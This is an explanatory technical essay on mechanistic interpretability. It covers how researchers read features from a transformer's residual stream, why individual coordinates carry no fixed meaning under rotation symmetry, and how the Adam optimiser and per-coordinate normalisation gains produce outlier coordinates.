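# Reading what a language model represents about a token from its residual stream

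## The residual stream and what it means to read it

The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Each layer of the network in turn adds to these numbers, and after the last layer they determine the model's prediction of the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, copy the list partway through and try to find out what it represents, such as that a word is part of an athlete's name or that a statement is false. The output alone shows little of this, since a model may compute many things about a word that don't appear in its answer.

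In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred the term "residual stream" to the older "embedding", partly because they believed the list at one word often holds information about other words too. This additional information makes the list worth reading.

### One token's path through the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a good model continues with "basketball", "Jordan" is one token. A token's place in the text is its token position, and the model keeps a separate vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each position. These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

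The vector for "Jordan" starts as an entry in the embedding, a fixed table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At this point the vector is the same whether the text is about the basketball player, the country or the river.

Each layer then makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. In models that write text from left to right, it moves information only forward, so "Jordan" can receive information from "Michael" but not from "sport", which comes later.

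The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the original length.

Call the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position the state, h. Each layer then does this:

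hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + update

where the update is the attention output plus the MLP output. Followed from the first layer to the last, the rule makes the final state a plain sum: the embedding plus everything that every layer added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central because it lets researchers split a state into the contributions of separate components. No layer overwrites the state. To get rid of something that an earlier layer wrote, a later layer has to add its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do so.

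After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the state to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the result into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position. At "of" the model should give "basketball" a high probability, while at "Jordan" it predicts the next token, perhaps "plays" or "was".

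A model with no layers would go straight from embedding to unembedding, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything else has to come from the updates that layers add. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced those updates in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using the names of 1,500 athletes. Attention in the first two layers brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and MLP layers 2 to 6 add what the model learned in training about the full name. From then on, the athlete's sport is easy to recover from the state at that position. This largely agrees with earlier work by Geva, Bastings and colleagues in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The words "plays the sport of" come after the name, so the state at "Jordan" contains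 nothing from them, and the sport must come from the name alone. Later attention heads carry it to "of".

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input or context that the model represents, such as "is a city" or "is about basketball". Researchers look for features along directions in the vector space rather than in single entries of the vector, because nothing in the architecture ties a feature to one entry. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A direction φ is a vector with as many entries as the state h, and the dot product φ · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products) measures how far the state extends along it.

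The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store features as directions, and that the features in a state add up:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in this state. The state at "Jordan" would be a weighted sum of the directions for "basketball", "surname" and every other feature the early layers added. This suits the architecture because a layer multiplies the state by a matrix, and each row of that matrix computes a dot product with one direction.

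It is harder to say how far the hypothesis is true, partly because people mean different things by it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that the feature is not one of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

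Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a state, to tell black discs from white ones, and the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they trained the probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 per cent. The states represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

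A vector of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis says that models get round the limit by storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This has a cost for anyone reading the state. If every φ has length one, the reading for feature j comes out as

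φⱼ · h ≈ αⱼ + Σ αᵢ(φⱼ · φᵢ), summed over all features i other than j

which is the true strength plus a little leakage from every other feature in the state. The leakage stays small as long as few features are active at once. There is certainly pressure on space: by the reckoning of Elhage and colleagues, the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Still, superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Barez and colleagues note that this can also happen when there are enough neurons to go round.

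To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers intervene by changing the state during a run and observing how the output changes. They can remove the part of the state that lies along the direction (ablation), add more of the direction (steering), or copy in part of the state from another run (patching).

### Present, used, sayable

A readout is whatever a method returns for a given state. Suppose the readout for the state at "Jordan" is "basketball". This could support three different conclusions: that the state contains this information, that the model uses it later, or that the model is disposed to say it. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but experiments have shown that they are not always true together.

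Presence, the weakest claim, means that a suitable decoder can recover the property from the state. Lee and colleagues define this exactly for linear decoders: the state h represents a feature linearly if there is some matrix W and offset b such that Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error below a chosen tolerance over a stated range of inputs. This definition does not refer to later layers.

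Whether a model uses the information in its residual stream depends on the later layers that read it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket must be closed next. Removing the directions the probes found for depth and distance made almost no difference to performance, so the model could do without them. Blocking attention to the bracket that must be closed next ruined performance. The two tests aren't fully comparable because they remove different kinds of thing, and a second copy of the depth might have survived the ablation.

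The same gap appears in full-sized language models, though less starkly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decodes which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models it tests, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. In one of the four, Qwen3 14B, the directions that gave reasonable accuracy only weakly affected the words the model predicted. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

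A model's state can also encode an answer that the model is not disposed to give. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures one version of this gap. On questions about cause and effect, it takes the rate at which a linear readout of the state gives the answer the evidence supports, and subtracts the rate at which the model's own "Yes" or "No" does. It counts an answer as encoded only if the readout reverses when the causal direction reverses, and if readouts along random directions do no better than chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers an explanation of how such gaps can arise. A probe can learn any direction that separates the two answers, but the model's output can use only the difference between the two answers' rows in the unembedding. If the state separates the answers along some other direction, a probe can recover the information but the model does not express it. This happens often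 early in training. For example, states in Pythia-6.9B encode whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural before the model's output reflects it.

A model can also be disposed to produce a word later without being likely to produce it next. "Basketball" is an unlikely next token after "Jordan", but the residual stream state at "Jordan" makes the word more likely a few tokens later.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic studied all three questions in the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their readout lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many texts. In one experiment, they showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped the readout's "Spanish" direction with its "French" direction. In another, they showed it fixed-width lines of text and swapped character counts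 in the forties for counts in the sixties.

| Task | Does the readout show the information? | Does the output follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language, or a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No, it stays in Spanish |
| Say how many characters a line has | Yes | Yes, in one case from 46 to 65 |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | Almost never | No |

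The samples are small, eight passages for language and eleven for line width, but the pattern was consistent across them. In the last row, the model breaks its lines at about the right column, so it must be using the count in some form that this readout does not pick up. In the second row, "Spanish" does appear in the readout, but overwriting this trace of the language changes nothing, so the model must be relying on another. An intervention with no effect therefore shows only that the model did not need this copy of the information, as it may well have used a different one.

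### What every reading takes for granted

Every method of reading a state assumes that the researcher picked the right layer and position. In the Jordan example, the state at "Michael" doesn't represent the sport, and the state at "Jordan" hardly represents it until after the early MLP layers. The best layer varies with the feature and the model. One study that Lee and colleagues cite looked for truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and similar traits in a 28-layer model, and found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15. Failing to find a feature at one layer and position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. But searching every layer and position will turn up some good scores by luck, so researchers have to confirm them on fresh data.

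Reading a feature from the residual stream also assumes that its direction stays the same from one context to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a couple of examples, the false answers moved to the "true" side. Because the direction might have tracked only the expected answer, they fitted a new one with opposite-day examples included, and it held up under that prompt. It still reversed when they replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, though only for questions on that topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia. Answers to basic science questions stayed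 roughly where they were. The direction may represent something like "true for the character the model is playing", an interpretation they consider consistent with their results. Either way, a monitor that treated the direction as a measure of truth would have misjudged the answers that reversed.

The last assumption is that the decoder, the procedure that turns the state into a readout, adds nothing of its own. A large enough network trained on the states at "Jordan" could learn that "Michael" plus "Jordan" means basketball, and would report the sport from layers where the model has not yet recalled it. This is one reason many researchers keep their probes linear. A language model that describes states in words brings even more knowledge of its own. Even a linear decoder can add something if its training rewards the wrong thing. For example, the tuned lens learns a map from each layer to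 the model's final prediction. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer, and so misses the intermediate steps.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence for any interpretation, and this applies to even the simplest decoders. The logit lens feeds an intermediate state into the model's final normalisation and unembedding. It isn't trained, so it can't pick up extra knowledge. But it assumes, as *J-Space* (2026) explains, that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, so when it returns gibberish at an early layer, the state may still hold plenty of information in different coordinates.

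## Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

A state is a list of numbers, but each number need not measure one property of the token, so a researcher can't simply look up what coordinate 1,507 stands for. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the residual stream has no privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out, because rotating the stream together with its matrices leaves the model's output unchanged.

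### The rotation argument

To rotate a vector, multiply it by an orthogonal matrix Q, one whose transpose undoes it (QᵀQ = I). Each part of a layer reads the state through one matrix, W_in, and writes its result back through another, W_out. Let σ stand for whatever happens in between. In an MLP, σ is the nonlinear function applied to each entry. In attention, it covers the computing of the weights and the mixing of information across positions. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment,

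h_next = h + W_out σ(W_in h)

Now build a second model from the first. Replace every embedding vector e with Qe, every W_in with W_in Qᵀ, every W_out with Q W_out, and the unembedding W_U with W_U Qᵀ. Then follow one token through it:

1. The state starts as Qh where the first model had h.
2. The layer reads (W_in Qᵀ)(Qh) = W_in h. These are the same numbers as before, so σ returns the same result.
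3. The layer writes Q W_out σ(W_in h). Added to Qh, this gives Q h_next, the old next state, rotated.
4. After the last layer the scores are (W_U Qᵀ)(Q h_final) = W_U h_final.

The two models give every token the same score on every text, but each coordinate in one is a weighted sum of all the coordinates in the other. Q could have been any rotation, so infinitely many models have different coordinates but identical outputs.

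The same Q must apply throughout the model, because the residual connection adds each layer's output to everything that came before. All layers therefore share one set of coordinates, but the model can use different directions at different depths. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) found in *SliceGPT* that the directions along which states vary most differ from one block to the next.

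### What normalisation changes

The argument so far still holds if we replace the rotation Q with any invertible matrix A, and Qᵀ with A⁻¹. But real models normalise the state before each layer reads it, which narrows the choice of A.

Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. The gains act on single coordinates, but one can fold them into W_in, because multiplying by the gains and then by W_in is the same as multiplying by one combined matrix. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that, once the gains are folded in, every orthogonal Q leaves the output unchanged. Stretching the stream along one axis can change the output, because it lengthens some states more than others and no fixed matrix can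 correct for that afterwards. Scaling the whole stream by one factor doesn't change the output, because the normaliser divides the factor out (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero).

Some older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the part of the state that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm therefore singles out that direction, so a rotation that moves it is no longer a symmetry. This exception concerns only one direction among thousands, and no layer can read anything stored there. Building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream also removes the exception, because it turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the output.

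All this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained model and found that rounding made a negligible difference.

### A worked example

In a two-dimensional stream with state h = (3, 1) and reading direction w = (1, 0), the reading is w · h = 3.

Rotating the state h = (3, 1) and the reading direction w = (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives h' = (1.41, 2.83) and w' = (0.71, 0.71). Every coordinate has changed, but w' · h' is still 3. Someone who kept reading the feature from the first coordinate would now get 1.41 instead.

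Stretching the first axis of the original state by 2 gives (6, 1). The reading direction then has to shrink to (0.5, 0) to keep the reading at 3, since 0.5 × 6 = 3. In general, when states change from h to Ah, reading directions have to change from w to A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. A direction that someone adds to the state, as in steering, changes from v to Av, just as the state does. Applying that rule to the reading direction in this example would turn it into (2, 0) and give a reading of 12 instead of 3.

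A rotation Q transforms a probe's weights and a steering vector by the same rule, because the inverse of Q is its transpose. This makes it easy to forget that they are different kinds of object, and so does storing both as arrays of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* lists published work that uses one as the other.

The stretch also changes angles. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) is 0. After the stretch they become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The two directions now look similar, even though every reading, if properly converted, gives the same result as before.

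The following table, which draws on the same paper's longer list, shows what each kind of change preserves.

| Quantity | Rotation | Scaling everything equally | Stretching some axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a single coordinate | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Reading w · h, with w converted to match | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of dimensions a set of states spans | Same | Same | Same |
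| Cosine between two directions | Same | Same | Changes |
| Which directions carry the most variance | Same | Same | Changes |
| Length of a state, distance between states | Same | Changes | Changes |

### What this means for cosine similarity

Researchers often use cosines to argue that two features are related or that a new direction matches an old one. This is partly justified in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm. The architecture permits rotations and equal scaling, which preserve cosines, so a cosine is at least a property of the model. With LayerNorm, it is safer to subtract each vector's mean from its coordinates first, because the raw cosine also includes the one component that no layer can read.

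Cosine similarities between an attention head's keys also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The head computes its weights from dot products between query and key vectors. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix, and the key matrix by that matrix's inverse transpose, leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the angles between keys. Rotary position encoding, which many models use to mark word order, restricts the choice of matrix, but the permitted matrices can still change the cosines. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* gives the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys that have high cosine similarity to one another. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function.

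Even a well-defined cosine between residual stream vectors can also be a poor guide to meaning. Later layers read the stream through matrices that may magnify one direction a hundredfold and ignore another, whereas the ordinary dot product weights all directions equally.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, began from this difficulty at the model's output. There the probability of a word y depends on the dot product between the final state λ and the word's unembedding vector γ(y). Change every γ to Aγ and every λ to A⁻ᵀλ, and all the probabilities stay the same. Training rewards the model only for its probabilities, so it gives no reason to think that the ordinary dot product between two unembedding directions means anything. (A complete network with RMSNorm has less freedom than this,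 since it cannot produce the stretched states. That still doesn't make the ordinary dot product the right one.)

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing an inner product, a rule for multiplying two directions together, that matches how concepts behave in language. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't make both changes at once. Under a causal inner product, the directions of separable concepts are always perpendicular.

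To find one without listing thousands of concepts, they add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept reveals almost nothing about a separable one. Learning that the word is French doesn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. This leads to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension, and the simplest member is

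⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The authors say they have no principle for preferring this member to the others.

Stretching an axis doesn't change this inner product. For example, if the covariance of the unembedding vectors is the identity matrix, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a product of 0. Stretching the first axis by 2 turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1) and raises the variance along that axis to 4, so the new product is (2 × 2)/4 + 1 × (−1), which is still 0. If the assumptions hold, multiplying a concept's reading direction by the inverse covariance, Cov(γ)⁻¹, also gives the direction to add to a state to change that concept without changing separable ones. In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that the product reflected the structure of the concepts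 they tried.

The value of that finding is doubtful. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that dividing out the covariance pushes all the vocabulary's vectors towards being perpendicular, whatever they mean, and would make them exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as words. The paper reruns a follow-up experiment by members of the same group, with the same code, on new sets of words. Words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way. Categories made of random objects showed the same pattern, and so did an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers. This criticism doesn't invalidate the definition, but it does mean that perpendicular directions under it are weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as independent.

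The Chicago group has since changed its answer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two states by how much their predicted probabilities differ. The same step can change the predictions by different amounts from different starting states, so no single inner product can capture this distance. The paper calls adding a probe's weights to a state a "type mismatch", the same confusion that gave 12 instead of 3 above. Its method instead converts the state into the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds the probe's weights to that average, and converts the result back into a state. The group tested this in Gemma 3 4B by trying to turn predictions of "maintain" into "maintains". Adding the probe directly sent much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while the new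 method mostly moved it from one verb form to the other. The theory covers only vectors that feed directly into a softmax, so it applies to the final state and does not settle the geometry of the middle layers.

### Why MLP neurons are different

The rotation argument works because no operation acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. Inside an MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each entry of the longer vector separately, so the architecture singles out these entries, called neurons, as axes.

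A small example shows why rotation fails for the neurons. The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output, as long as the matrices on either side change to match. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes a scheme for running a language model privately that uses this difference. The scheme disguises the residual stream with a rotation but only shuffles the neurons.

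Elhage and colleagues concluded that it makes sense to ask what an MLP neuron responds to, but not to ask the same of a single coordinate of the residual stream or of the queries, keys and values inside attention. MLP neurons form a privileged basis, which gives features a reason to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2021 the same researchers had found most MLP neurons harder to interpret than they had hoped, except for some about 5 per cent of the way through the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

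### More features than axes

Even if a rotation placed 4,096 features exactly on the axes of a 4,096-dimensional stream, each coordinate would still mix its own feature with parts of many others. Under superposition, the model stores more features than the stream has dimensions, and the remaining features would have to lie at an angle to the axes.

The size of the mixing is easy to estimate if the features point in random directions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a variance of 1/n. For n = 4,096 the typical overlap is therefore 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. The leaks from other active features (strength times overlap) have random signs and partly cancel, so it is their squares that add up. With 50 other features active at strength 1, the typical error is

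√50 / 64 ≈ 0.11

The reading for a feature of strength 1 will then usually fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and the reading for an absent feature between −0.1 and 0.1, which is enough to tell them apart. If a researcher checked 100,000 absent features and counted any feature with a reading above 0.5 as present, the researcher would get fewer than one false alarm on average.

Reading a single coordinate is far worse. In a basis with no special relation to the features, each axis is a random direction, so a feature of strength 1 contributes only about 1/64 to each coordinate. The other 50 features together contribute about 0.11, seven times as much as the signal.

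Even with the right direction, a reading becomes less accurate as more features are active. With 500 other features active, the typical error rises to 0.35, and the same check would produce more than 7,000 false alarms. Stronger features also cause larger errors, and a single feature of strength 20 leaks about 0.31 into every other reading. These figures are a baseline that assumes features are placed at random, which isn't true of trained models. Features that often occur together may overlap less than they would by chance, and related ones may overlap more. A reader can also reduce the error by choosing a w slightly different from the feature's own direction to cancel the most common leaks.

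### Rotated models in practice

SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models, relies on the rotation symmetry. It rotates the stream so that the first coordinate carries the most variance, the second the next most, and so on, and then deletes the last ones. The best rotation differs from block to block, so SliceGPT gives each block its own and adds a matrix to the residual connection to translate between them. On the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it could remove up to 25 per cent of the parameters while keeping 99 per cent of performance on standard tasks. The planned baseline was to delete the smallest rows or columns in the original coordinates, but after only a few deletions, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from below 30 into the thousands. This would be expected if information were spread across all the original coordinates, though other explanations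 are possible.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream to make its coordinates more alike, so that each number can be stored in 4 bits. Storing numbers this way works badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and the rotation spreads those large values across all the coordinates. Before rounding, the rotated model computes the same outputs as the original. After rounding to 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept 99 per cent of its performance. *DartQuant* (2025) builds on the same symmetry, and *ARO* (2026) uses it to design an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

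A probe trained on the original LLaMA-2 would give meaningless outputs on the rotated copy until someone multiplied its weights by the same Q. Reading a state therefore requires specifying directions, and these have to come from something that rotates with the residual stream. For "basketball", one candidate is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, which changes from w to Qw when the states rotate. Another is the average state at the names of basketball players minus the average at the names of other athletes.

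## Where trained models favour certain coordinates anyway

The rotation argument shows that a transformer could work equally well in any set of coordinates, but not that training treats all coordinates alike. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest on almost any text. Tim Dettmers called these emergent outliers and found some up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues set out to explain why these large values fall on single coordinates. This needs explaining because, in a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a feature in a random direction would give each coordinate only about 1/36 of its strength.

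### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and counted the coordinates that had at least one outlier, which they defined as a value with magnitude above 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, and the number grew with depth.

Since the cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, they also wanted a measure without one. They took the 1,280 numbers in a single state as a sample and computed its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

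kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

Here x runs over the coordinates and μ is their mean. The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width.

If the model favours no axes, the kurtosis of the state's entries should also be about 3. One standard way to choose a random direction is to draw each entry independently from a normal distribution, then rescale the vector to length one. The entries of a randomly placed feature direction therefore look like normal draws. Scaling these vectors by feature strength and adding them together preserves this, so a state built from random directions should look normal too.

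A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates have normally distributed values of typical size 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the axes, roughly 0.56 on each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

The real model behaved like the example. Its kurtosis was far above 3, but fell almost exactly to 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same states, so the large values belong to these particular axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, because features that lie on them could have normally distributed strengths. A high kurtosis can also come from a handful of coordinates, so it doesn't show whether the other 1,200 or so have any meaning.

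### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause, because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate both depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole state. The new model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another reason a trained model might favour certain coordinates. When a computer adds a tiny number to a huge one, rounding loses digits of the tiny one, so a model might do better to keep features of very different sizes in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model, which mixes the coordinates, changed its loss by less than retraining it from a different random seed does.

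Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation to what it read from the stream and reversed it on what it wrote, so the layers all computed in one basis while the stream carried information in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers computed in the same basis.

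Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and in both the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers looked at the states in the basis where the layers computed. This is hard to explain if the outliers serve to preserve numerical precision in the stream. With independent rotations, only slight tails remained in the layers' own bases, mostly in early layers, so the outliers also seem to need many layers working in the same basis. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers as "colluding" to produce them.

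### The optimiser

What remained was the optimiser. Most language models learn by Adam, which differs from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in how it uses the gradient, the list of numbers showing how fast the error changes with each weight. SGD moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for every single weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of the square of its gradient (v), and moves the weight by an amount proportional to

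m / √v

The division gives each weight its own step size, so the result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

An example with two weights shows that Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates. On the first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0). SGD would step along (3, 1) in the original coordinates both times.

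Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other causes, but said they had not proved it. The direct test is to train the same model with different optimisers. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to compress, summarises a comparison in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed past 100 under Adam and stayed much lower under SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, built an optimiser called OrthoAdam to separate Adam's speed from the axes it works in. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before changing the weights.

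They trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters and measured the average kurtosis across layers. All the models below also use a modified attention function.

| Gains in the normalisation | Optimiser | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole state | Adam | 140 |
| One for the whole state | RMSProp (Adam without the average m) | 70.5 |
| One for the whole state | SGD with momentum | 5.0 |
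| One for the whole state | SGD | 3.2 |
| One for the whole state | OrthoAdam | 3.0 |
| One per coordinate | Adam | 230 |
| One per coordinate | OrthoAdam | 381 |

OrthoAdam reached about the same perplexity as Adam, whereas the SGD models needed eight times as much training. Adam's per-weight averages are therefore a cause of the outliers, and a model can be about as accurate without the outliers.

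In the last row, each coordinate has its own gain, as in the normalisation of Llama models, and the outliers return even under OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues had earlier removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and the outliers stayed. Together, the two experiments suggest that Adam and separate gains are each enough to produce outliers. One can fold the gains into other weights once the model is trained, but during training each gain is a weight attached to a single coordinate, and that is apparently enough to make some coordinates grow.

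Adam doesn't force a model to have enormous values. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations in models trained with Adam and standard normalisation but with a modified architecture. Under normalisation, one huge coordinate shrinks all the others, and a model can use this to scale down a layer's input. The modified architecture provided another way to rescale, which made huge values less necessary. It is still unclear exactly how Adam's step sizes push a few coordinates ahead of the rest.

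### What the large values do

Kaul and colleagues regard the outlier coordinates as an artefact of the optimiser that reflects nothing in the input, because the same coordinates are large whatever the text. The model may still use them. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked all absolute values in the layer over 50,000 text fragments and called a coordinate an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1 per cent. Depending on the model, 4 to 38 coordinates out of several thousand qualified.

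Pythia 12B had 36 outlier coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed almost nothing. Zeroing the outliers also raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only the 36 outliers kept, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments, and was right 4.7 per cent of the time.

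The outliers raise the scores of common words by default, because those words have large entries in the unembedding matrix at the same coordinates. For the words they favour most, the 36 outliers contributed about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When a rarer word fits the context, the rest of the state can outweigh them. Five of the eight models followed this pattern. Removing the outliers made hardly any difference in OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, apparently because their contributions to the scores cancelled out. In a 12-billion-parameter version of StableLM, removing them reduced accuracy, but the model predicted fewer distinct tokens.

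So a few coordinates in the last layer have something like a fixed function, at least in some models. Their function is to affect the output rather than to represent a property of the token the model has read, so someone who found that coordinate 1,507 was large at "Jordan" would learn little about Jordan. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers.

Massive activations are another kind of extreme value. They occur only at particular positions, typically the first token or a punctuation mark, and mostly in middle layers. According to Macocco and colleagues, they can be a thousand times the average value, and a model rarely has more than four. They occur together with attention sinks, which are positions that attract a large share of attention for reasons unrelated to their content.

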